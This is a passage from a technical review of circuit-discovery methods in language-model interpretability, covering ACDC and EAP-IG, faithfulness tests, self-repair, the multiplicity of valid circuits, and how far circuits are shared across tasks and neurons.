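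After each trial cut, ACDC compares the output probabilities of H with those of the full network G. The comparison uses the KL divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The cut becomes permanent if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. If a cut raises the divergence from 0.100 to 0.103 and τ is 0.005, the edge goes. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already found all 68.

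The result of each ACDC test depends on which edges it has already cut. Suppose the output is right as long as edge A or edge B carries its clean value. If ACDC tests A first, cutting A doesn't change the output, so ACDC removes A. Cutting B would now break the output, so ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead.

Conmy and colleagues noticed in one experiment that the order mattered. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested this on the indirect-object task by shuffling the heads within each layer, whose order is arbitrary. With the same threshold, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit and 608 appeared in at least one.

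### Keeping the highest scores

Researchers can use less compute by ranking all edges or components by score and keeping the top ones. They either keep a fixed share, such as the top 5% of edges, or add edges until the circuit reproduces enough of the model's behavior, often 80%.

Whether the circuit includes edges A and B above depends on the direction of patching and the procedure used, even without measurement error. Noising gives both edges a score of zero, so the circuit excludes both, while denoising gives both a high score, so the circuit includes both. ACDC keeps exactly one.

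Edges that score well individually may also fail to form a connected route. Makou and colleagues ranked edges by EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients method, and kept the same number of top edges as ACDC had. In the four largest of their five Pythia models, these circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy on the copying task, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed up to five times as many edges to recover half of the model's accuracy.

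Other methods give every edge an adjustable switch and train all the switches together, rewarding correct output and penalizing the number of edges left on. This accounts for interactions between edges, but the result can depend on the random starting point.

### Testing a candidate circuit

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full network's behavior. A common formula, used for example by Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, is

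f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit corrupted, and ∅ is the model with everything corrupted. If m is 3 for the full model, −3 for the fully corrupted model and 1.8 for the circuit, then f = 4.8 / 6 = 0.8. This is the earlier patching score, applied to a set of components at once.

A circuit is sufficient if it does the task with everything else ablated, and necessary if the model fails at the task when the circuit is ablated. In the example with edges A and B, A alone is sufficient, but neither edge is necessary by itself. The pair is both sufficient and necessary.

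In many studies, these tests keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues compared this looser test with a stricter one that keeps only the selected connections. For the connections that Pythia-1.4b's circuits shared across all five token conditions, the looser test gave an accuracy 85 percentage points higher.

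A matched random control shows how much effect any set of that size would have. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit did better than all 100. For 69 of the circuits, removing the circuit left no correct answers. This is good evidence that the circuits matter, but random edges are an easy comparison because a few random edges will rarely form a path from input to output.

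Stricter controls match more than the number of components. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, compares each ablation with a disturbance unrelated to what the block computed, but of the same size and in the same place. If both do the same damage, the ablation reveals little about what the block computed.

### Self-repair

Necessity tests are hard to interpret when the rest of the network responds to the damage. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-mover heads from GPT-2 small. The logit difference, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28. Removing the eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

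McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had found the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers during factual recall. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, gave it a measure:

self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the right answer's logit. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

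Some of this compensation happens without a backup component. Ablating a head tends to make the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling step before the logits amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step.

Heads that normally lower the answer's logit can also help restore it when other heads are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair after removing GPT-2 small's name-movers to the model's two negative name-mover heads. These heads lower the logit of a name that the model is already about to output. Without the name-movers, the model predicts that name less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less.

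Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They studied four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging statements true or false. Instead of deleting an important neuron's signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer, and fitted

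E(λ) = own + γλ.

Suppose own = 1 and γ = −2. The component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. Someone who compares only these two cases would think the component had started to help, although the same rule gives both values. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the values at strengths in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights favor or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

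The same rule can describe a backup component that looks dormant. With own = 2 and γ = −2, a component contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 after the signal is removed. Gong and colleagues prove that such a component and an irrelevant one can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model, so no score based only on these measurements can distinguish them.

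Gong and colleagues therefore rank heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows once the name-movers are removed. This ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. As a control, they searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 most similar to the name-movers in depth, damage and overall change to the output. Removing those trios instead lowered the figure to 40%, so the method's success depended on removing the name-movers specifically.

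### Counting every explanation of a small network

Self-repair makes a circuit hard to measure, but a more basic worry is that several circuits may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list all the candidate circuits. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

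They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85 circuits, they then looked for ways to assign each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found an average of about 536 such assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activations, when swapped between inputs, behaved like the algorithms' intermediate values. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

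The count of 85 circuits may overstate the problem. The test required perfect accuracy but not the smallest possible circuit, so some of the 85 could differ only by a connection that does nothing. Such connections would not explain why two different algorithms both passed the causal test.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

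Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that a network can have many valid explanations. An explanation that predicts a network's behavior and lets people control it may be useful even if others work equally well. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. But having many explanations matters more when comparing networks. If two identical networks each have thousands of valid explanations, two researchers could easily pick different ones and wrongly report that the networks differ.

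### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but a small group of neurons has few enough subsets to list them all. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) listed all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets for groups of 12 neurons.

Yavuz started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, the model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. Yavuz wanted to know how many of the neurons in such a group are needed, and whether other neurons would work as well. Yavuz's experiments used smaller models and different neurons, so they don't test Goodfire's group.

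In each case, Yavuz chose the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by a gradient estimate. The interventions changed only the last token of the prompt. The margin is the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen alternative.

The first study tested the model Qwen3-0.6B on ten two-option questions about capital cities, such as Paris or Stockholm. Zeroing the 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to rephrased questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the 12 neurons cut the margin by 24%. By the usual standards, this group looks like part of a capital-city circuit.

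Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The activations were almost the same for every question, typically differing by 0.12 from an average size of about 2.5. The model needs this nearly constant signal, but there is no sign that it carries information about Paris. The group is like component b in the network y = 2a + b, which mattered under zero ablation but not under patching. A comparison with random neurons can't reveal this, because they don't supply the constant signal.

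The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions and kept those that a model could answer. For each, he recorded the activations of 12 neurons on the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and patched them into the full question. The answer "flips" if the model then prefers the intermediate name, here Simba.

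| Model | Chains tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Neurons in the smallest subset that flips | Flipped chains with disjoint subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The selected neurons had similar effects on rephrasings of the same question but little effect on other chains, so they were much more specific than the capital-city group. Some of the effect was still general disruption, because activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin about half as much as those from the matching first step.

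The last column of the table shows how many chains had two subsets with no neuron in common that each flipped the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, and in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the pattern exploratory.

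The pattern may partly follow from arithmetic. If the neurons' effects add up and all push the same way, two disjoint subsets can both flip the answer only when the whole group moves the margin by more than twice its original size. That is easier when the margin is small, whether or not the model contains a backup route. The effects did roughly add up, although the larger subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of their parts.

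Other features of the design make these counts uncertain. Yavuz judged the disjoint subsets by their margins and did not check what text the model would generate. Each question had only one random group. Choosing neurons mainly for their individual effects could also miss neurons that matter only in combination.

### Many circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for an alternative to a whole circuit by training edge switches to find one indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, then searching again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges but share only 96, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. With either circuit alone, the model scores the right name above the wrong one every time.

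This overlap is about double the 46 or so edges that two random sets of those sizes would share, although Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. There are also signs of a common core, since 11 edges appeared in all 20 searches with the penalty, when chance would give none. Using only those 11 edges, the model picked the right name more than 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues reduced this core to three edges that still reach 86.7%. The edges form a single route from the input through the first MLP block to head 7 of layer 10, and then to the output. They argue that even this route isn't essential, because when they split the sentences by the order of the names, they found other accurate circuits without it.

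The three-edge circuit also illustrates how a circuit can be sufficient without describing how the full model gets its answer. Head 7 of layer 10 is one of the two negative name-movers. With every other edge set to zero, it receives nothing that would let it favor one word over another, so it must attend equally to all of them. It then probably lowers each name's logit once per mention, which leaves the unrepeated name with the higher logit. That would solve the task without the duplicate-token, S-inhibition or name-mover heads that the intact model uses.

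How much a circuit has to reproduce affects how many circuits qualify. With one search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34% when circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, but by only 6.4% when they just had to get the answer right. This fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that networks trained on more gates had fewer valid explanations.

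### Different circuits, or different mechanisms?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what it means when one task yields different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits they found for rare and common tokens carry out the same computation, while Rai and colleagues conclude that variants of one task can rely on different mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues used the same task for every frequency range. The model saw five tokens, then a target, ten distractors and the same five tokens again, and had to output the target. Adding the edges found for only one range to the edges common to all conditions improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on that range. They also swapped internal activations between sequences. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in sequence at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether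 the two sequences came from the same range.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue token and use a memorized table after another. Ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that using the table depended on MLP blocks. In these models, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

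Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, wording or subject matter. For example, indirect-object sentences could have two people or three. In three models, they took the top 5% of edges for each variant as its circuit and measured how faithful that circuit was on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the test. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

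One of their tasks asks what a box contains after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C." In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found using questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

These results mostly don't conflict, because the studies varied different things. Changing how common a token is leaves every step of the copying procedure in place, while asking about the eighth item in a list instead of the first may require different steps. The findings agree where the tasks are most alike. Rai and colleagues also included repeated-sequence completion, and all nine of those pairs transferred in both directions.

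They also agree that overlap is a poor guide to transfer. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from rarer tokens reached 92.1% accuracy on common ones, but circuits from common tokens reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this might well have counted as a one-way failure. Makou and colleagues explain it by size, since the rare-token circuits were larger and included most of the common-token circuits' edges. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that a one-way result can mean one mechanism contains the other. Their noise estimate came from resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't cover differences between repeated searches. Rai and colleagues' best evidence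 for separate mechanisms is the seven pairs that failed both ways.

A single circuit can also contain separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions in equal parts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, as good as or better than circuits found for each task separately. Those separate circuits almost completely failed on each other's task, with faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12. High faithfulness on a dataset therefore doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism for all of it.

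### What this means for comparing networks

Two networks can yield different circuits because the searches settled on different valid answers. Makou and colleagues measured this effect within one network, Pythia-1.4b, by repeating their search with fresh tokens of the same frequency. Pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by 38.5% on average, yet performed equally well on each other's test data. An overlap of 38% between two networks would therefore not be evidence that the networks differ, even with a perfect way of matching their components. Using different attribution methods for the two networks would add another source of disagreement.

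Repeating the search in each network gives a baseline for comparing circuits. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping only the edges that most of the searches select. They also recommend testing each circuit on the other condition's data, which is more informative than measuring how much the circuits overlap. If the two networks were trained separately, running one's circuit in the other first requires a rule for matching their edges.

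## Circuits shared by different tasks within one network

Sharing between tasks is the easiest kind to measure because it doesn't require matching components across networks. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about it. Li and Subramani found that removing the circuit for one task can hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on that task. Han, Andreas and colleagues, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found that different kinds of tasks rely on largely separate neurons.

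### Names and colors in GPT-2 Medium

Early circuit studies explained one task at a time. If a model used separate circuits for every task, the full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) looked for reuse by comparing the indirect-object circuit with the circuit for a task about colored objects. In the second task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a green cup, a red pen and a brown leash, and asks for the color of one of them. A solved example comes first so that the model answers with a color.

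The experiments used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads, because GPT-2 small does poorly on the color task. Path patching revealed three steps. Suppose the prompt mentions a red pen and then includes a question about the pen's color. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pen" has occurred before. "Content-gatherer" heads bring this information from the question to the end of the prompt. Mover heads then attend to "red" and copy it into the output.

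The indirect-object task has the same first and last steps as the color task, and mostly the same heads carry them out. In the middle step, the indirect-object task uses S-inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, while the color task uses content gatherer heads to steer them toward the right color.

The indirect-object and color circuits contain 32 heads in total, and 25 of them belong to both, an overlap of 78%. The other seven are the three S-inhibition heads and a negative name-mover, which are only in the indirect-object circuit, and the three content gatherers, which are only in the color circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes, 29 and 28 heads, would overlap by about 4%.

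Some pairs of tasks in GPT-2 Medium share fewer components. Merullo and colleagues found a circuit of 18 components, half of them MLP blocks, for completing a sentence with a later year. Four of the 18 are also in the color circuit, and three are in the indirect-object circuit.

### Using one circuit to repair another

A head that belongs to two circuits may do a different job in each, so Merullo and colleagues also tested how the shared heads respond to a signal from the indirect-object circuit. GPT-2 Medium always answers the color question with one of the three listed colors, but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The S-inhibition heads are active during the task, but they spread their attention over all three colors and the answer to the solved example, so they give the mover heads no useful signal.

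If the mover heads respond to S-inhibition heads as they do in the indirect-object task, a correct signal from those heads should improve the model's answers. The researchers forced the three S-inhibition heads and the negative name-mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no previously right answer became wrong. Changing only the S-inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative name-mover gave 78.1%.

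The rise in accuracy is less informative than it looks, because the intervention specified which colors were wrong. The negative name-mover head lowers the logit of any token it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was bound to raise accuracy.

The behavior of the mover heads is better evidence. After the change to the S-inhibition heads, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer's logit roughly tripled. The heads whose contribution grew most tended to be those that path patching had ranked as the most important movers (a rank correlation of 0.69). So the S-inhibition heads can steer the movers between colors as well as between names, but GPT-2 Medium doesn't use this connection well on the color task. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late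 for the S-inhibition heads, which are in the middle layers.

### Sequences, strings and the problem of shared answers

Li and Subramani cite two later studies that found more cases of reuse between similar tasks. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2024) found that related sequence-continuation tasks rely on a shared sub-circuit. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) found that similar operations for editing strings of symbols had overlapping circuits. Circuits could also be combined to represent more complex operations, which suggests that they work as modules.

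*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no" and acknowledges that the components they share may handle the answer rather than the evidence for it. Li and Subramani raise the broader objection that a component may appear in two circuits simply because every task needs it. Testing this requires tasks that have little in common.

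### Grammar compared with facts and reasoning

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, compares a wider range of tasks. Five "formal" tasks test the form of language, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, and five "functional" tasks test facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. The distinction comes from neuroscience, where many researchers hold that the brain regions for language are separate from those for reasoning.

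In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked connections by EAP-IG and took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. These circuits averaged 0.7% to 3% of all connections, depending on the task. The median overlap between two tasks' circuits was 11%, whereas random circuits of those sizes would overlap by at most about 1.5%.

If the models had a distinct network for language, two formal tasks should overlap more than a formal and a functional one. The difference was small, at 15% against 11%. The largest overlaps were between obviously similar tasks. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 43%, and the indirect-object task, the color task and a task about tracking objects in boxes overlapped by 27% on average. This supports Merullo and colleagues' pairing of the indirect-object and color tasks in newer models, although the overlap measured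 in connections is far below the 78% measured in heads.

Every circuit included every MLP block. Excluding the parts common to all the circuits lowered the median overlap between tasks only from 11% to 10%, so those parts don't explain most of the overlap between particular tasks.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle did find a difference between formal and functional tasks when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between a formal and a functional task. All of these values are low, so no circuit was a good substitute for another. Still, when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits worked on them, the five formal tasks formed their own group. This division was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components and with neurons, which they define as single coordinates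 of a component's output.

### The same question about an image and a text

With a model that accepts images, researchers can keep the task the same and change only whether the input is an image or text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) wrote image and text versions of five tasks for three vision-language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to count the bananas in either a picture or a list of words.

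They treated each head or MLP neuron at each token position as a separate component, and took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. The text circuits contained 7% of the components on average and the image circuits 15%. To correct for these sizes, they rescaled the overlap:

(overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap).

A score of 0% means two circuits overlap no more than random circuits do, and 100% means they are identical. The average score was 18%. It was close to zero for the components that process the picture or the list, 12% for those that process the question, and 38% for those at the final position, where the model answers.

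The 12% is surprisingly low, given that the question has the same wording in both versions. But faithfulness hardly changed when Nikankin and colleagues swapped the question parts of the text and image circuits, or when they swapped the final parts. It fell much more when they swapped the parts that process the picture or list.

So the two sets of question components seem interchangeable even though they're mostly different. The model may have two sets of components for one job, or many sets could do it and each search happened to find a different one. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because Makou and colleagues' repeated searches on a single task found different but equally good circuits. On either explanation, the overlap understates how similarly the model handles the two versions.

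These models are usually less accurate on the image versions than on the text versions. Nikankin and colleagues found that the models' activations for images come to resemble those for text only in later layers. Copying the later image activations back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap on average.

### When another task's circuit does as much damage

Li and Subramani asked whether a circuit found for one task is specific to that task. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice question about colors, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B.

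For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored all units and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons.

Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. With EAP-IG scores, median reuse was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for neurons. With relevance patching, the figures were 78.4% and 4.5%. So the model uses much the same heads and MLP blocks on every example of a task, while most of the top-scoring neurons change from one example to the next.

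They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse across examples | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
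| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Given the gap of 0.7 points, we learn little about addition, for example, just from seeing accuracy on addition fall after the addition circuit is removed. Removing the circuit for science questions might have lowered it nearly as much.

These circuits had passed a comparison with matched random controls, which Li and Subramani drew from outside the circuit. That comparison is limited because the EAP-IG circuits contain more than half of the MLP blocks in every model, which leaves too few outside the circuit for a control with the same number of blocks. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it compares the circuits with each other.

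The large share of MLP blocks also explains much of the overlap between tasks, which averaged 56% for the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. An example's circuit contains 24 components, and for most tasks nearly all of them are MLP blocks. Two circuits made up entirely of MLP blocks would share at least 22 of them, an overlap of at least 85%, whatever the tasks are.

A method's bias toward certain components also explains why EAP-IG and relevance patching gave such different circuits for the same task. For the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks make up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit and 19% of the relevance-patching circuit. A method that consistently favors MLP blocks will produce similar circuits for different tasks, and those circuits will differ from the ones produced by a method that favors attention heads.

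In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits overlap less. On average, the indirect-object circuit shares 28 components with another task's circuit, while 32 components are only in the indirect-object circuit and 30 are only in the other. Even so, the average specificity gap in this model was slightly negative, at −0.6 points. The damage seems to come mainly from the shared components. When Li and Subramani used a stricter rule that kept only components appearing in every example's circuit, removing the components two tasks shared did the most harm to every task except addition.

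Addition was also the only task with components clearly specific to it. Without the components found only in the addition circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the components found only in its circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

Neurons gave a much more specific result, except on the indirect-object task, where removing the neurons that recurred across examples left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B using sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the examples had no effect on accuracy, but removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that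 select the name vary between examples. A method that keeps only recurring units would therefore miss the features that select the name.

### Separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues used many more tasks and six much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks cover four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), reasoning about physical objects (9), and reasoning about people (9). They chose the domains to correspond to four networks in the human brain, though they note that neuroscientists haven't tested many of the individual tasks.

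Each test item was a pair of prompts with a small difference that changed the answer, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Han and colleagues scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching at the last token of the prompt and summed each neuron's scores over all pairs in a task. They kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest positive totals, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

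The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9% means that about 23% of the neurons in each set are also in the other, and 3.0% means about 6%. The researchers rescaled the overlaps only for a diagram, where each task's total is one.

An overlap of 3.0% is small, but it is about 60 times what chance would give for sets of this size, so the domains are not fully separate.

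Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons chosen for one task also affected performance on another. While the model did the second task, they replaced those neurons' activations with the values from an altered version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't. All six models showed this difference, but its size varied a lot between domains.

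| Neurons chosen for | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The result for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Much of the damage also came from inserting misleading values rather than from losing the neurons' normal contribution. In Qwen2.5-32B, the loss for formal reasoning was 32.9 points when the neurons' values were replaced with those from the altered prompt, 8.0 when they were replaced with averages and 6.2 when they were replaced with zeros. The losses were still larger within a domain than between domains under all three methods.

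The same pairs of tasks also tended to overlap most in different models. Han and colleagues ranked the task pairs by overlap within each model, then compared the rankings for each pair of models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.70. Ignoring ties, this means that if one model has more overlap between tasks A and B than between C and D, another model does too about 85% of the time. This comparison doesn't require matching neurons between models, because it uses only the overlaps within each model.

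Part of this agreement reflects the four domains. If two models agreed perfectly that same-domain pairs overlap more than cross-domain pairs, but agreed on nothing else, their tau across 46 tasks would be about 0.40. A tau of 0.70 therefore suggests that the models also agree on finer distinctions between tasks, though it doesn't show that they solve those tasks with the same algorithm.

### What the tasks in a domain have in common

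Tasks in the same domain resemble each other in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Several of the arithmetic tasks are the same kind of sum written in digits or in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks use one prompt template. Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording could explain the overlaps between circuits. Circuits for two tasks from the same domain still overlapped more than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The difference was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three simpler measures of prompt similarity, but 0.14 with a model trained to judge sentence similarity.

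Han and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small on all 46 tasks. It did well on the language tasks but nearly always failed the reasoning tasks, because it tended to prefer the same answer for both prompts in a pair. Excluding the language tasks, its circuits overlapped only 1.6 times as much within domains as between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times for the large models on all the tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation between domains depends on being able to do the tasks and isn't built into the prompts.

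Some of the shared neurons could still handle answers rather than reasoning. The scores come from the last token before the answer, where neurons that promote numbers could matter for every arithmetic task. Testing GPT-2 small wouldn't reveal such neurons, because if the model doesn't distinguish between two sums, its number-promoting neurons will have similar activations on both and get low scores.

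### How much depends on the size of the unit

Two tasks can use the same large components of a network even when they use mostly different neurons. Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons in each of its 26 MLP blocks. Suppose two tasks each use 1,000 neurons chosen at random from the whole model. They would share about four neurons, an overlap of 0.2%. But each block would contain about 38 of each task's neurons, so counting blocks would give an overlap of 100%, and removing any block would damage both tasks.

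The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from Li and Subramani, who changed the units while keeping the models, tasks and scoring methods the same. Switching from heads and MLP blocks to neurons raised the specificity gap from 0.7 to 29.4 points. The overlap between tasks also fell to 19% or less in every model, except for the two sets of science questions, which still overlapped by 35% to 56%. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models, where similar tasks share neurons and dissimilar tasks mostly don't. The size of the unit therefore explains most of the apparent conflict between the two studies.

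Size may not be the only reason, because the neuron circuits also leave out attention heads. Merullo and colleagues compared mostly heads and found a clear difference between similar and dissimilar tasks, so heads might be more specific than MLP blocks. Li and Subramani's results are mixed. In the Gemma models, their relevance-patching circuits contain a larger share of heads than their EAP-IG circuits, and the average specificity gap was about 13 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads also make up much of the relevance-patching circuits, but the gap was close to zero.

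The measured overlap also depends on how many neurons a researcher keeps. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison with larger and smaller sets. The last column below gives the expected overlap between random sets of the same size, p/(2 − p), where p is the fraction of neurons kept.

| Share of neurons kept | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
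| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

The overlap within a domain is 5.4 times the overlap between domains for the smallest sets but only 1.4 times for the largest. Chance explains some of this drop but not all of it, since both overlaps are well above chance even at 5%. The highest-scoring neurons seem to be the most specialized, and larger sets add neurons that many kinds of tasks use.

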